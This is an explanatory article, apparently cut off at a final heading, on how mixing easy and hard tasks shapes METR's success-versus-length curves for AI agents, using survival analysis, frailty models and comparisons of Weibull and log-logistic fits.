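# How differences between tasks shape the success-versus-length curves of AI agents

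## Success-versus-length curves and the idea of a failure rate

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks without human help. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A success-versus-length curve plots an agent's probability of success against human time, which is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known curves in 2025. METR uses each curve to find the agent's time horizon, the human time at which its success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts the 50% horizon at 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and at 110 minutes for its o3 (2025).

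Analysts also use the curve to infer how agents fail. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford started this line of work with *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which he treated the length of a task as a kind of lifetime and asked how likely an agent is to go wrong in each further minute of work. The inference can mislead because two tasks that both take a person an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent, and a curve that pools many such tasks can bend in a way that the curve for any single task would not.

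### How METR makes the curve

Most of the recent statistical work uses Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 version of METR's task collection. It holds 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between about a minute and 30 hours. Another 66 are single-step software tasks of a few seconds each, and five are eight-hour research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. The tasks range from picking out which of four file names is a shell script, which takes a person 3 seconds, to speeding up a trading simulator thirtyfold by writing code for a graphics processor, which is a day's work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according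 to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

METR measures human times by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four attempts per task. The human time is the geometric mean of only the successful attempts. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledges that counting a failed six-hour attempt as proof that the task takes more than six hours would lengthen the measured times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. Most of the longest tasks relied on estimates when METR (2026) announced the suite, with measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The fit nevertheless treats every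 human time as exactly known, as ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, though *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR has more recently used six runs. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail, and where the score is continuous, METR sets the pass mark at human-level performance. The results go into a table with one row per run, which lists the AI, the task, the run, whether it passed, and how long the task takes a human. The table does not include the time the agent took. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours.

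For each agent METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. With t for human time, the success probability is

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β, the log-logistic slope, sets how steeply success falls around h. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so that a family of twenty near-copies does not swamp the rest. For the error bars, METR refits the curve many times on random redraws of families, tasks and runs.

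Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.8 this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 20% horizon of four hours. With β = 2 those would be 30 minutes and two hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. (The slope here goes with natural logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian write the model in base 2, and a slope in that form needs dividing by 0.69 before it goes into the horizon formula.)

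The curve estimates an average, which Nguyen and Fithian define as the expected success rate over all tasks of human time t in the population from which the suite comes. A 50% success rate at one hour could mean that the agent has a 50% chance of passing each one-hour task, or that it always passes half of them and always fails the rest.

### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until a failure, such as a patient dying, a light bulb burning out or a radioactive atom decaying. It needs three quantities, which can be defined with a made-up example. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at one long task, and an observer can tell in which hour each run goes irreparably wrong.

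| Hours into the task | Runs not yet failed | Share of remaining runs that failed in the past hour | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 20% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 70 | 12.5% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 65 | 7% | 0.43 |

The survival function S(t) is the probability of not having failed by time t, so here S(2) = 0.70. The hazard is the rate of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. The third column gives an hour-by-hour version of the hazard, which falls in this example. The cumulative hazard adds up the hazard from the start to time t and equals −ln S(t), so at two hours it is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. Its increase over each hour is the average hazard in that hour, here 0.22, 0.13 and 0.07.

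The number of failures per hour can fall even when the hazard is constant, because fewer runs are left to fail. If 20% of the remaining runs fail every hour, 100 runs become 80, then 64, then about 51, so failures per hour drop from 20 to 16 to about 13.

### Three families of curve

Analysts of agent data mostly use one of three formulas for S(t). It helps to write all three in terms of the same h, the time by which half the runs have failed.

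The **exponential** curve is S(t) = 2^(−t/h). Its hazard is constant at 0.69/h, so every minute carries the same risk of failure. An agent halfway through a four-hour task has the same chance of getting through the remaining two hours as a fresh agent has on a two-hour task. Doubling the length of a task squares the success probability. This is Ord's model, in which h is literally a half-life.

The **Weibull** curve is S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), with hazard (0.69κ/h) × (t/h)^(κ−1). The extra parameter κ is the shape. At κ = 1 the curve is exponential. Below 1 the hazard falls: failures crowd into the early part of the work, and an agent that has got past the start is on safer ground than it was. With κ = 0.5, for example, the hazard halves each time the elapsed time quadruples. Above 1 the hazard rises, as it would if small errors piled up until they sank the run. (The letter κ is for a curve fitted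 to many tasks pooled; k is for the same parameter inside one task.)

The **log-logistic** curve is METR's formula, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Its hazard is (β/t) × (1 − S(t)). For β at or below 1, the hazard falls from the start. With β = 1 it is 1/(h + t), which at t = h is half its initial value. For β above 1, it climbs to a peak and then falls. Because the hazard eventually falls for every β, anyone who fits METR's curve and reads it as a survival curve is assuming a declining hazard at long lengths, whatever the data show.

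### From task lengths to survival times

Kwa and colleagues at METR took the logistic form of their curve from psychological testing, where it relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to the question's difficulty. They measured difficulty by the time a task takes humans. They did not present the result as a survival curve, and converting it into one requires an assumption.

Doctors in a clinical trial record when each patient dies, but METR's table doesn't show when a run went wrong. Each task has one length, and the only observation is whether the run had failed by the end. Often there would be no moment of failure to record, such as the equivalent of minute 40 of a two-hour task, because an agent can make a mistake early, notice it and repair it, and the scoring program examines only the final result. The time axis is also awkward because it counts minutes of human work,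 which the agent gets through at an uneven speed.

A trial observes each patient at many times, whereas the agent data cover many tasks observed once each. To get a survival curve from these data, an analyst has to let one-hour tasks stand in for the first hour of eight-hour tasks. This relies on the prefix assumption that a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer task of the same kind. If it holds, the success rate on t-minute tasks equals S(t), the probability that a run on a longer task is still sound after t minutes.

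Ord puts the intuition as a question: "Isn't a 16-hour task just one 8-hour task after another?" For some work, this is roughly true. If the job is to convert two hundred data files by hand, each in its own format, and every one must come out right, then a job with fifty files closely resembles the first quarter of it. Ord's argument for a constant hazard treats a task in this way, as a chain of subtasks that the agent must all pass. It makes no difference whether an hour's work is divided into six ten-minute pieces or into one 20-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces.

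Most of METR's tasks are not like that, partly by design. METR wants coherent units of work that nobody could trivially split up, and it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its model example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what came before. METR therefore tries to exclude repetitive work, for which the prefix assumption is safest.

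The longer tasks in the suite also differ in kind from the shorter ones. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a person a minute, but it does not resemble the first minute of rewriting a trading simulator, which a programmer would spend reading code. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the one-minute mark, where the single-step questions give way to HCAST. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AIs from the pass and fail records of 26 AIs. They found that difficulty hardly changes between human times of 2 and 30 minutes, though it rises fairly steadily outside that range. This flat stretch much more likely comes from the choice of tasks, with the two-minute and thirty-minute tasks being of different sorts, than from a changing failure rate. Read as a survival curve, it would mean that agents go wrong in the first two minutes, almost never in the next 28,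 and then begin failing again.

The curve still summarizes how agents do on tasks of various lengths, and a horizon can be defined without the prefix assumption. That assumption is needed to describe a failure rate *during* a task.

### Why the shape matters

A curve's shape determines the success rates it predicts for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If the 50% horizon is rounded to an hour, a log-logistic curve with β = 1 and a Weibull curve with κ = 0.82 both pass through the two points. An exponential curve has only one parameter, so one fitted to the one-hour point misses the 15-minute point.

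| Human time | Exponential | Weibull (κ = 0.82) | Log-logistic (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 0.1% | 6% |

With a couple of hundred tasks, the exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves are hard to tell apart for task lengths up to an hour. At 16 hours, the success rate predicted by the log-logistic curve is nearly fifty times the Weibull prediction, and the exponential prediction is effectively zero.

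The choice of curve also changes the headline numbers. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR refitted its data with alternatives including Weibull curves and flexible splines. For recent models, reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Much of this difference comes from the easiest tasks. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two, and the logistic formula can fit these failures only by flattening the whole curve. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. With no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at long durations, a few failures on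 trivial tasks had been adding hours to the 50% horizon.

Some analysts also read the curve's shape as evidence about how agents fail. Ord judged by eye that an exponential fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the log-logistic did, and took this as indirect evidence that tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. He called this evidence only suggestive and left the formal comparison of fits to others. Some analysts have since argued that agents' hazards decline, meaning that an agent well into a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started. Both conclusions attribute the hazard computed from the pooled curve to an agent working on one task. Even if the prefix assumption held perfectly, that would be valid only if all tasks of the same length had the same hazard.

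## Why mixing easy and hard tasks makes the failure rate appear to fall

Suppose an agent is given two jobs that each take an hour. One is adding type annotations to a small, tidy code library, which mostly repeats things language models have seen many times. The other is finding out why a server crashes about once a week, which gives the agent many chances to settle on a wrong explanation and build on it. If the risk of going wrong is constant throughout each job but much higher in the second, the failure rate for the two jobs pooled together is not constant.

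To isolate the effect of mixing tasks, we can change one assumption of Ord's half-life model and let the hazard λ differ from task to task. The prefix assumption still holds, and each task's hazard is constant, measured in failures per human-hour, so the agent passes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt).

### Half easy, half hard

Say that at every length half the tasks have λ = 0.2 and half have λ = 2. The agent's half-life is then about three and a half hours on the easy kind and 21 minutes on the hard kind. The pooled success rate is

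S(t) = ½ e^(−0.2t) + ½ e^(−2t)

and the aggregate hazard is the speed at which this curve drops divided by its height.

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Pooled success | Easy tasks' share of the passes | Aggregate hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.10 |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 37% | 64% | 71% | 0.72 |
| 1 hour | 82% | 14% | 48% | 86% | 0.46 |
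| 2 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 97% | 0.25 |
| 4 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | 99.9% | 0.20 |

The aggregate hazard falls more than fivefold, although each task's hazard is constant, because easy tasks make up a growing share of the passes. At one hour, 85.8% of the passes come from easy tasks and 14.2% from hard ones. The aggregate hazard is the average of the two hazards, weighted by those shares: 0.858 × 0.2 + 0.142 × 2 = 0.46. By four hours the agent passes almost no hard tasks, so the average falls to about 0.2, the hazard of the easy tasks.

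The pooled curve crosses 80% at about 13 minutes and 50% at about 54 minutes. An agent with the same constant hazard on every task and the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 17 minutes. The two curves differ more on longer tasks. At 3.6 hours, four times the 50% horizon, the success rate is 24% for the mixture and 6% for the constant hazard.

These figures happen to be close to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. A constant hazard predicts a ratio of 0.32, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error. He may have been right, but the two-kind example gives 0.245 without any noise. Because its numbers are hand-picked, the example shows only that a tenfold difference in hazard between two halves of a suite would be enough to produce such a low ratio.

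### The slope is minus a variance

The same thing happens with any spread of hazards. Write E[…] for an average over all the tasks. The pooled curve is S(t) = E[e^(−λt)]. Each task's own curve drops at the rate λe^(−λt), so the aggregate hazard, call it m(t), is

m(t) = E[λ e^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)]

This is a weighted mean of λ. Each task counts in proportion to e^(−λt), its chance of having survived to t, so m(t) is the mean hazard among survivors. Differentiating the fraction gives

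m′(t) = −E[λ² e^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)] + (E[λ e^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)])²

The first term is minus the survivors' mean of λ², and the second is the square of their mean λ. Together they make minus the variance:

m′(t) = −Var(λ among survivors at t)

The variance of the survivors' hazards is never negative, and it is zero only if they all have the same hazard. So the aggregate hazard falls whenever the survivors' hazards differ, whatever their distribution, and it falls fastest when they vary most. In the two-kind example, the variance is 0.81 at the start, 0.39 after an hour and about 0.002 after four hours, when the survivors are nearly all of the same kind and the aggregate hazard has almost stopped falling.

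If hazards also change inside tasks, one more term appears. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, a catalogue of such formulas for demographers, give the general version:

slope of the aggregate hazard = average slope of the within-task hazards among survivors − variance of the hazards among survivors

In studies of human mortality, this effect means individuals age faster than populations. For agents, it means the aggregate hazard always falls more steeply, or rises less steeply, than the average within-task hazard. A mildly rising within-task hazard can therefore produce a falling aggregate hazard.

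### Aircraft, convicts and the word "frailty"

Engineers studied this problem before demographers named it. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted 2000), Frank Proschan, who worked at Boeing, examined how long the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets ran between failures. R Documentation's *Failures of air conditioning equipment*, which describes the copy of his data included with the statistics software R, lists 213 intervals from Boeing 720s. Pooled, the intervals suggested a decreasing failure rate, as if a system became more reliable the longer it ran without failing. But the intervals for each aeroplane followed an exponential distribution, which has a constant failure rate, and that rate varied across the fleet. Proschan explained the pooled pattern with a theorem that a mixture of distributions whose failure rates stay constant or fall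 has a failure rate that never increases. He added that mixing might well explain falling rates in other fields.

Proschan could determine whether mixing made the failure rate appear to fall because he had a series of intervals between failures for each aeroplane. METR's table gives only one length per task, so it doesn't allow the same check.

Social scientists had also modelled differences in risk between people. *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, by the demographers James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin, traces the idea to a 1954 analysis of labour turnover that let workers differ in how likely they were to leave. In 1979 Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard applied it to mortality and called the unobserved multiplier on a person's risk of death "frailty", which their model holds fixed for life. Frail people tend to die first, so a cohort's average frailty falls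 as it ages, and its death rate rises more slowly than any one member's risk.

The most readable account is Vaupel and Yashin's *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985). One of its examples starts from the finding that convicts become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out of prison. Each ex-convict could be gradually settling down, but the rate could also fall without anyone changing. Suppose there are two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, with constant hazards of 0.01 and 0.06 per unit of time. If 80% start out incorrigible, the pooled hazard falls from 0.05 on release to about 0.014 after 75 units, because most of the incorrigible have already gone back to prison. Vaupel and Yashin don't claim that this is what happens to convicts, only that the falling rate is no evidence against it.

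They also warn that policies that act on individuals can go wrong when they are based on the pattern of a whole population. A team that believed agents become more reliable after the first hour might combine short jobs into long runs so that more of the work happens after that hour. If the failure rate falls only because easy and hard tasks are mixed, combining the jobs would not help.

Demographers had found many pairs of populations in which one has the higher death rate in youth and the lower one in old age. Vaupel and Yashin also reproduce this pattern, by giving the robust members of both populations the same risk and the frail members of one population a higher risk. Similarly, suppose agents A and B both have a hazard of 0.2 on easy tasks, while on hard tasks A has a hazard of 1 and B has 2. B is never better than A on either kind of task. Yet at two hours B's aggregate hazard is 0.25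 and A's is 0.33, because B has already failed nearly all of the hard tasks and A has not. B's success rate is still lower, at 34% against 40%, so an analyst who compared only the hazards at long lengths would wrongly rank B above A.

### Gamma frailty and METR's own curve

A real suite presumably has a continuous spread of hazards rather than two kinds of task. The usual way to model this spread is to give each task the hazard Zλ, where λ is now the average hazard and Z, the task's frailty, follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance σ². The gamma distribution covers only positive values and can take many shapes. When σ² is small, the frailties cluster around 1, and when it is large, most are close to zero and a few are very high.

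The pooled curve then has an exact formula, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let a = 1/σ². The gamma density is proportional to z^(a−1) e^(−az). To find the survivors at t, multiply it by the survival probability e^(−zλt):

z^(a−1) e^(−az) × e^(−zλt) = z^(a−1) e^(−(a+λt)z)

The result is another gamma density, with a + λt where a used to be in the exponent. Its total area, relative to the original, is the fraction that has survived, (a/(a+λt))^a. Putting σ² back in gives the pooled curve:

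S(t) = (1 + σ²λt)^(−1/σ²)

The survivors' mean frailty is a/(a+λt), and multiplying it by λ gives the aggregate hazard:

m(t) = λ / (1 + σ²λt)

Vaupel and Missov credit both results to the 1979 paper. As σ² approaches zero, S(t) approaches the exponential e^(−λt) and the hazard becomes constant. For any σ² above zero, the hazard starts at λ and keeps falling as t increases. At the 50% horizon, it is 2^(−σ²) times its starting value.

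| Frailty variance σ² | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Aggregate hazard at the 50% horizon, relative to the start | Success at 4 times the 50% horizon | Success at 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 6% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 28% | 14% |

The row for σ² = 1 repeats earlier numbers because the formula there reduces to S(t) = 1/(1 + λt), which is METR's curve with β = 1 and h = 1/λ. A suite of tasks with constant hazards and gamma frailties of variance 1 therefore produces exactly this curve, and the suite's hazard halves between the start and the 50% horizon. The curve is close to a typical agent's, since the slopes in Kwa and colleagues' data are about 0.8 to 1. Other frailty distributions produce the slopes below 1. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture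 of constant hazards can produce every log-logistic curve with β at or below 1 and none with β above 1.

This explanation would require failure rates to vary across tasks according to a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, which is an exponential distribution whose 90th percentile is 22 times its 10th. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the most forgiving tenth of tasks would have half-lives of more than 6.6 hours, and the least forgiving tenth would have half-lives under 18 minutes. That is a wide range for tasks that take humans the same time, though it does not seem absurd for a suite that runs from cybersecurity to machine learning. The match between the two formulas is not evidence that this spread exists.

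Vaupel and Missov give several reasons why demographers favour the gamma distribution. Most are matters of convenience, such as the short derivation above. The more substantive reason is that, for a broad class of starting distributions, the frailties of the survivors come to resemble a gamma distribution as survival approaches zero. This gives some support for using a gamma at the long end of a curve, but not at the short end, where most of METR's tasks are.

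### The Laplace transform

Both the two-kind example and the gamma calculation average e^(−sZ) over tasks and then substitute s = λt. Mathematicians call this average, taken as a function of s, the Laplace transform of the distribution of Z:

L(s) = E[e^(−sZ)]

The pooled curve S(t) is the Laplace transform of the frailty distribution, with time in place of s. An analyst can therefore use a table of Laplace transforms to look up the curve for a given spread of difficulty, or to find a spread that would produce a given curve. The method also works when hazards change over time. If every task's hazard is its frailty Z times a shared baseline hazard, then S(t) = L(H(t)), where L is the Laplace transform of the distribution of Z and H(t) is the baseline's cumulative hazard.

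The two ends of the curve carry different information about the spread. Near t = 0, with λ again standing for each task's own hazard,

−ln S(t) ≈ (mean of λ) × t − ½ (variance of λ) × t²

The cumulative hazard therefore starts rising at the average rate, then falls below that straight line by about half the variance times the length squared. This is the variance identity applied at the start, before any task has failed. At long lengths, the curve depends almost entirely on the tasks with the lowest hazards. In the two-kind example, no task has a hazard below 0.2 per hour, so after the first couple of hours the pooled curve is nearly exponential. It gives 2% success at 16 hours. METR's formula with β = 1 and the same 54-minute horizon gives 5%, because it implies a gamma distribution of hazards, which includes some tasks with hazards arbitrarily close to zero. The long end of an agent's curve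 therefore depends heavily on whether the suite contains long tasks that the agent would almost never fail.

### Counting steps, and the Lindy effect

Agents work in discrete steps, such as running a command or editing a file, and the effect appears there too. Let each step of a task ruin the run with probability q, so that the agent survives n steps with probability (1 − q)^n. If q varies between tasks and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average of (1 − q)^n over q is 1/(n + 1). A run that has survived n steps then fails at the next one with probability

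1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

This failure rate is one half at the first step, one third at the second and one tenth after eight safe steps, though q never changes within a task. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the same formula two centuries ago for the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn is black after n white ones, when the number of black balls is unknown.

A more realistic spread of q, one that doesn't make half of all runs fail at the first step, is just as easy to handle. Let q have the density b(1 − q)^(b−1), which concentrates near zero as b grows. The average of (1 − q)^n is then b/(b + n), or 1/(1 + n/b). This is again METR's formula with β = 1, now with a horizon of b steps. For b = 60, the risk of failure is 1 in 61 at the first step and 1 in 121 at the step after 60 safe ones.

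*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), written two years before Ord's half-life paper, starts from Laplace's urn. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have more life ahead of them the longer they have lasted. For example, a book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one published three years ago. Ord showed that a constant hazard of unknown size is enough to produce this effect, though writers on the subject often assume that it requires a falling hazard.

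He offers two interpretations. In one, a population contains things with different hazards, and the fragile ones drop out early. In the other, a single thing has an unknown hazard, and each day it survives is evidence against the higher values. The second is useful to somebody watching an agent work, if they can tell whether the run is still sound. In the two-kind example, a run that is sound after two hours is on an easy task with 97% probability. Its chance of getting through the next hour is 80%, against 48% for a fresh one-hour task drawn at random. The observer has good reason to be more confident, even though the agent has not become better at the task.

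Ord then lets the hazard rise over time. If it grows as any power of time, and its scale is uniformly uncertain, the pooled hazard still falls in the long run. If it grows exponentially, the pooled hazard no longer falls. For example, with a gamma frailty of σ² = 1 and a hazard that doubles in every task once per half-life of the pooled curve, the pooled curve is exactly exponential, which Ord later read as a sign of constant hazards.

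Ord recognized that the mixing problem could affect his half-life model. In a footnote to the paper, he wrote that some tasks are plausibly easier than others per unit of time, that the curve for the whole suite would then have a thicker tail than an exponential, and that each task could have a constant hazard even if the aggregate curve did not show it. He had raised the same point in the main text about METR's curve for human workers, which pools people of differing ability.

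### Nothing dies in a task suite

The formulas come from populations whose members disappear over time. In a cohort of people born in the same year, most of the frail have died by ninety, and the survivors are all members of the original cohort. A task suite does not lose tasks as task length increases. METR's four-hour tasks were written separately from its one-hour tasks, and the agent attempts the hard ones along with the easy ones. "Survivors at four hours" can therefore only mean the four-hour tasks that the agent passes.

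In demography, frailty is a property of a person, but here it is a property of a task and an agent together, since a task with a low failure rate for one model may have a high one for another. Two agents that attempt the same suite can therefore have different values of σ², and so differently shaped curves, even if each agent's failure rate is constant within every task.

The formulas apply to agents only if the mix of hazards is the same at every length. This assumption concerns which tasks a benchmark's designers collected at each length. Zhao states it separately from the prefix assumption, and either could hold without the other.

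In the two-kind example, the apparent change in hazard depends heavily on how the share of easy tasks varies with length. With easy tasks making up half the suite at every length, success is 48% at one hour and 22% at four. Suppose the designers had trouble finding long tasks that anybody could finish, dropped the hardest ones, and ended up with 80% easy tasks at four hours. Success there would be 36%, and the hazard would seem to fall much faster than it does from mixing alone. Suppose instead that easy tasks made up only 11% of the four-hour tasks. Success would then be 5%, which is what a constant hazard predicts from 48% at one hour. The suite would appear to have a single half-life even though the hazards of its two kinds of task differ tenfold.

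The tasks in METR's suite could get either harder or easier per hour of human time as they get longer. Most long tasks with a low hazard per hour are probably repetitive, so METR's avoidance of repetitive work would make its long tasks harder per hour. But long tasks that nobody who tried them could finish have no measured time and are less likely to be in the suite, which would make its long tasks easier per hour. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes also suggests a changing mix, with the 30-minute tasks easier per minute of human time than the 2-minute ones.

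## Fitting a curve and judging what its shape shows

When Ord proposed a constant hazard in 2025, he drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents. Some agents' results were closer to his exponential and others to METR's log-logistic. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two and because he thought a constant hazard was much more likely a priori. He attributed the difference between the predicted ratio of horizons, 0.32, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.25 to noise. He claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant, and he offered the exponential as a baseline for measuring departures.

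### The Weibull fits and Ord's change of view

In January 2026 another analyst refitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which include the exponential as the special case κ = 1. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), reports the results and withdraws his earlier hypothesis. Every AI had a κ below 1, by a statistically significant margin. The values clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed from one generation of models to the next, while the other parameter, which sets the overall level of the hazard, improved a great deal. (Zhao gives the range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. The human value was lower still, at 0.37.)

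Ord was convinced because κ fell below 1 for every model. He did not count the better fit as evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. A κ below 1 means that agents do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than his half-life model predicted, and worse on shorter ones. With κ = 0.6, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of 9 minutes, compared with 19 minutes under the half-life model.

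He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low κ would have explained this perfectly, but the fitted κ was close to other models' values. He suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy to support further conclusions.

The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because all of them attempted the same tasks. If a mixture of easy and hard tasks pulls the pooled hazard down for one model, it will probably do so for the others, so twenty models with κ below 1 are far from twenty independent confirmations. The stability of κ across generations also fits this explanation. If a new model fails half as often per minute as its predecessor on every task, its pooled curve is the old curve stretched to twice the length, with the same κ. A hazard that falls within tasks in the same way for every model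 would also keep κ stable.

METR's slopes already implied that κ is below 1, as the Weibull fits also find. At the 50% horizon, a log-logistic curve with slope β is as steep as a Weibull curve with κ = β/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72β. Kwa and colleagues' horizons imply slopes of 0.8 to 1, which correspond to κ between 0.58 and 0.72.

### How METR compared the curves

In METR's March 2026 note on its modelling choices, Alexander Barry tried eleven alternatives to the organisation's standard fit. Three were variants of the logistic. One gave every AI the same slope, one capped success at 99.5% so that even the easiest task kept a small chance of failure, and one combined this cap with some variation in success rates between tasks. He also tried the Weibull curve and the Cauchy, a sigmoid with much thicker tails, as well as versions of the logistic and Cauchy fitted by least squares, which makes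 them less sensitive to surprising failures. The remaining four assumed no formula and smoothed the observed success rates in different ways.

A curve can fit its data well and still predict other tasks badly, so Barry tested each method on held-out tasks. He removed all of one AI's attempts at one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and scored its predictions for the missing family. He repeated this for every AI and every family. Leaving out whole families matters because tasks within a family can be near-copies, and a near-copy left in the data would reveal the result being predicted.

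The logistic curve with one slope for all AIs predicted best on both of Barry's measures of error. He had started by pulling each AI's slope partway towards the average, and predictions kept improving the harder he pulled, until all the slopes were equal. With about 230 tasks in about 80 families, a slope fitted to one AI depends heavily on which tasks happen to be at each length. A shared slope averages out some of this noise. The shared slope also had a slight advantage in the test because the other AIs' attempts at the left-out family stayed in the data, though one shared number can't carry much information about a particular family.

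This makes differences between agents' slopes hard to interpret, though it doesn't prove that all agents have the same slope. If one agent has κ = 0.6 and another 0.8, an analyst should not conclude that the first improves more over the course of a task than the second.

The Weibull curve, local smoothing and most of the logistic variants came close behind, with similar errors. Held-out prediction therefore gives no reason to choose between the Weibull and the log-logistic. Ord reports that the log-logistic fitted slightly better in the January analysis, but he still leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori. Richer formulas would not help much with the present suite, which METR noted in January has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

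### Other things that flatten a curve

A low β or κ can have causes unrelated to hazards. One is rare failures on very short tasks, as in METR's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's fit maximises the likelihood of the observed results, which heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. Suppose an agent passes nine out of ten runs on tasks that take a person a minute. The log-likelihood of those runs is 3.7 units lower under a curve that predicts 99.9% success than under one that predicts 90%. If the agent passes six out of ten runs near the horizon, predicting 50% instead of 60% there lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.2 units. A single failure on a trivial task can therefore outweigh considerable misfit near the horizon, making the best-fitting logistic flatter.

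Some of these failures may happen at the same rate whatever the length of the task, for example because the agent misreads the required output format. Barry's 99.5% cap roughly allowed for them, and was suggested by research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. Even a small fixed failure rate can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. An agent with a constant hazard, a half-life of four hours, and a separate 2% chance of failing a task of any length would pass 97.7% of one-minute tasks and 49% of four-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has κ = 0.63, although the hazard never changes after the start and all tasks of a given length are equally hard.

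METR's fitting procedure itself was another cause until 3 March 2026. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood alone, the code maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

The second term is a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often add one to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but here it pulled every β towards zero, and Barry calls it a mistake. For a strong agent, most tasks in the suite are shorter than its 50% horizon, so flattening the curve over those tasks makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. For a weak agent, the curve crosses 50% at a shorter length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons across all models.

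The measured ratio of 0.25 that Ord compared with 0.32 predates this correction, so the penalty may account for part of the gap. The penalty doesn't account for the shallow slopes of recent models, because Zhao fitted the same type of curve with almost no penalty and still found β below 1 for nine of the ten strongest models in Time Horizon 1.1.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, so some tasks recorded as an hour are really 20-minute tasks and others are three-hour tasks. Grouping them at the same recorded length has the same effects as any other mixture of easy and hard tasks.

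### Many hazards for the same curve

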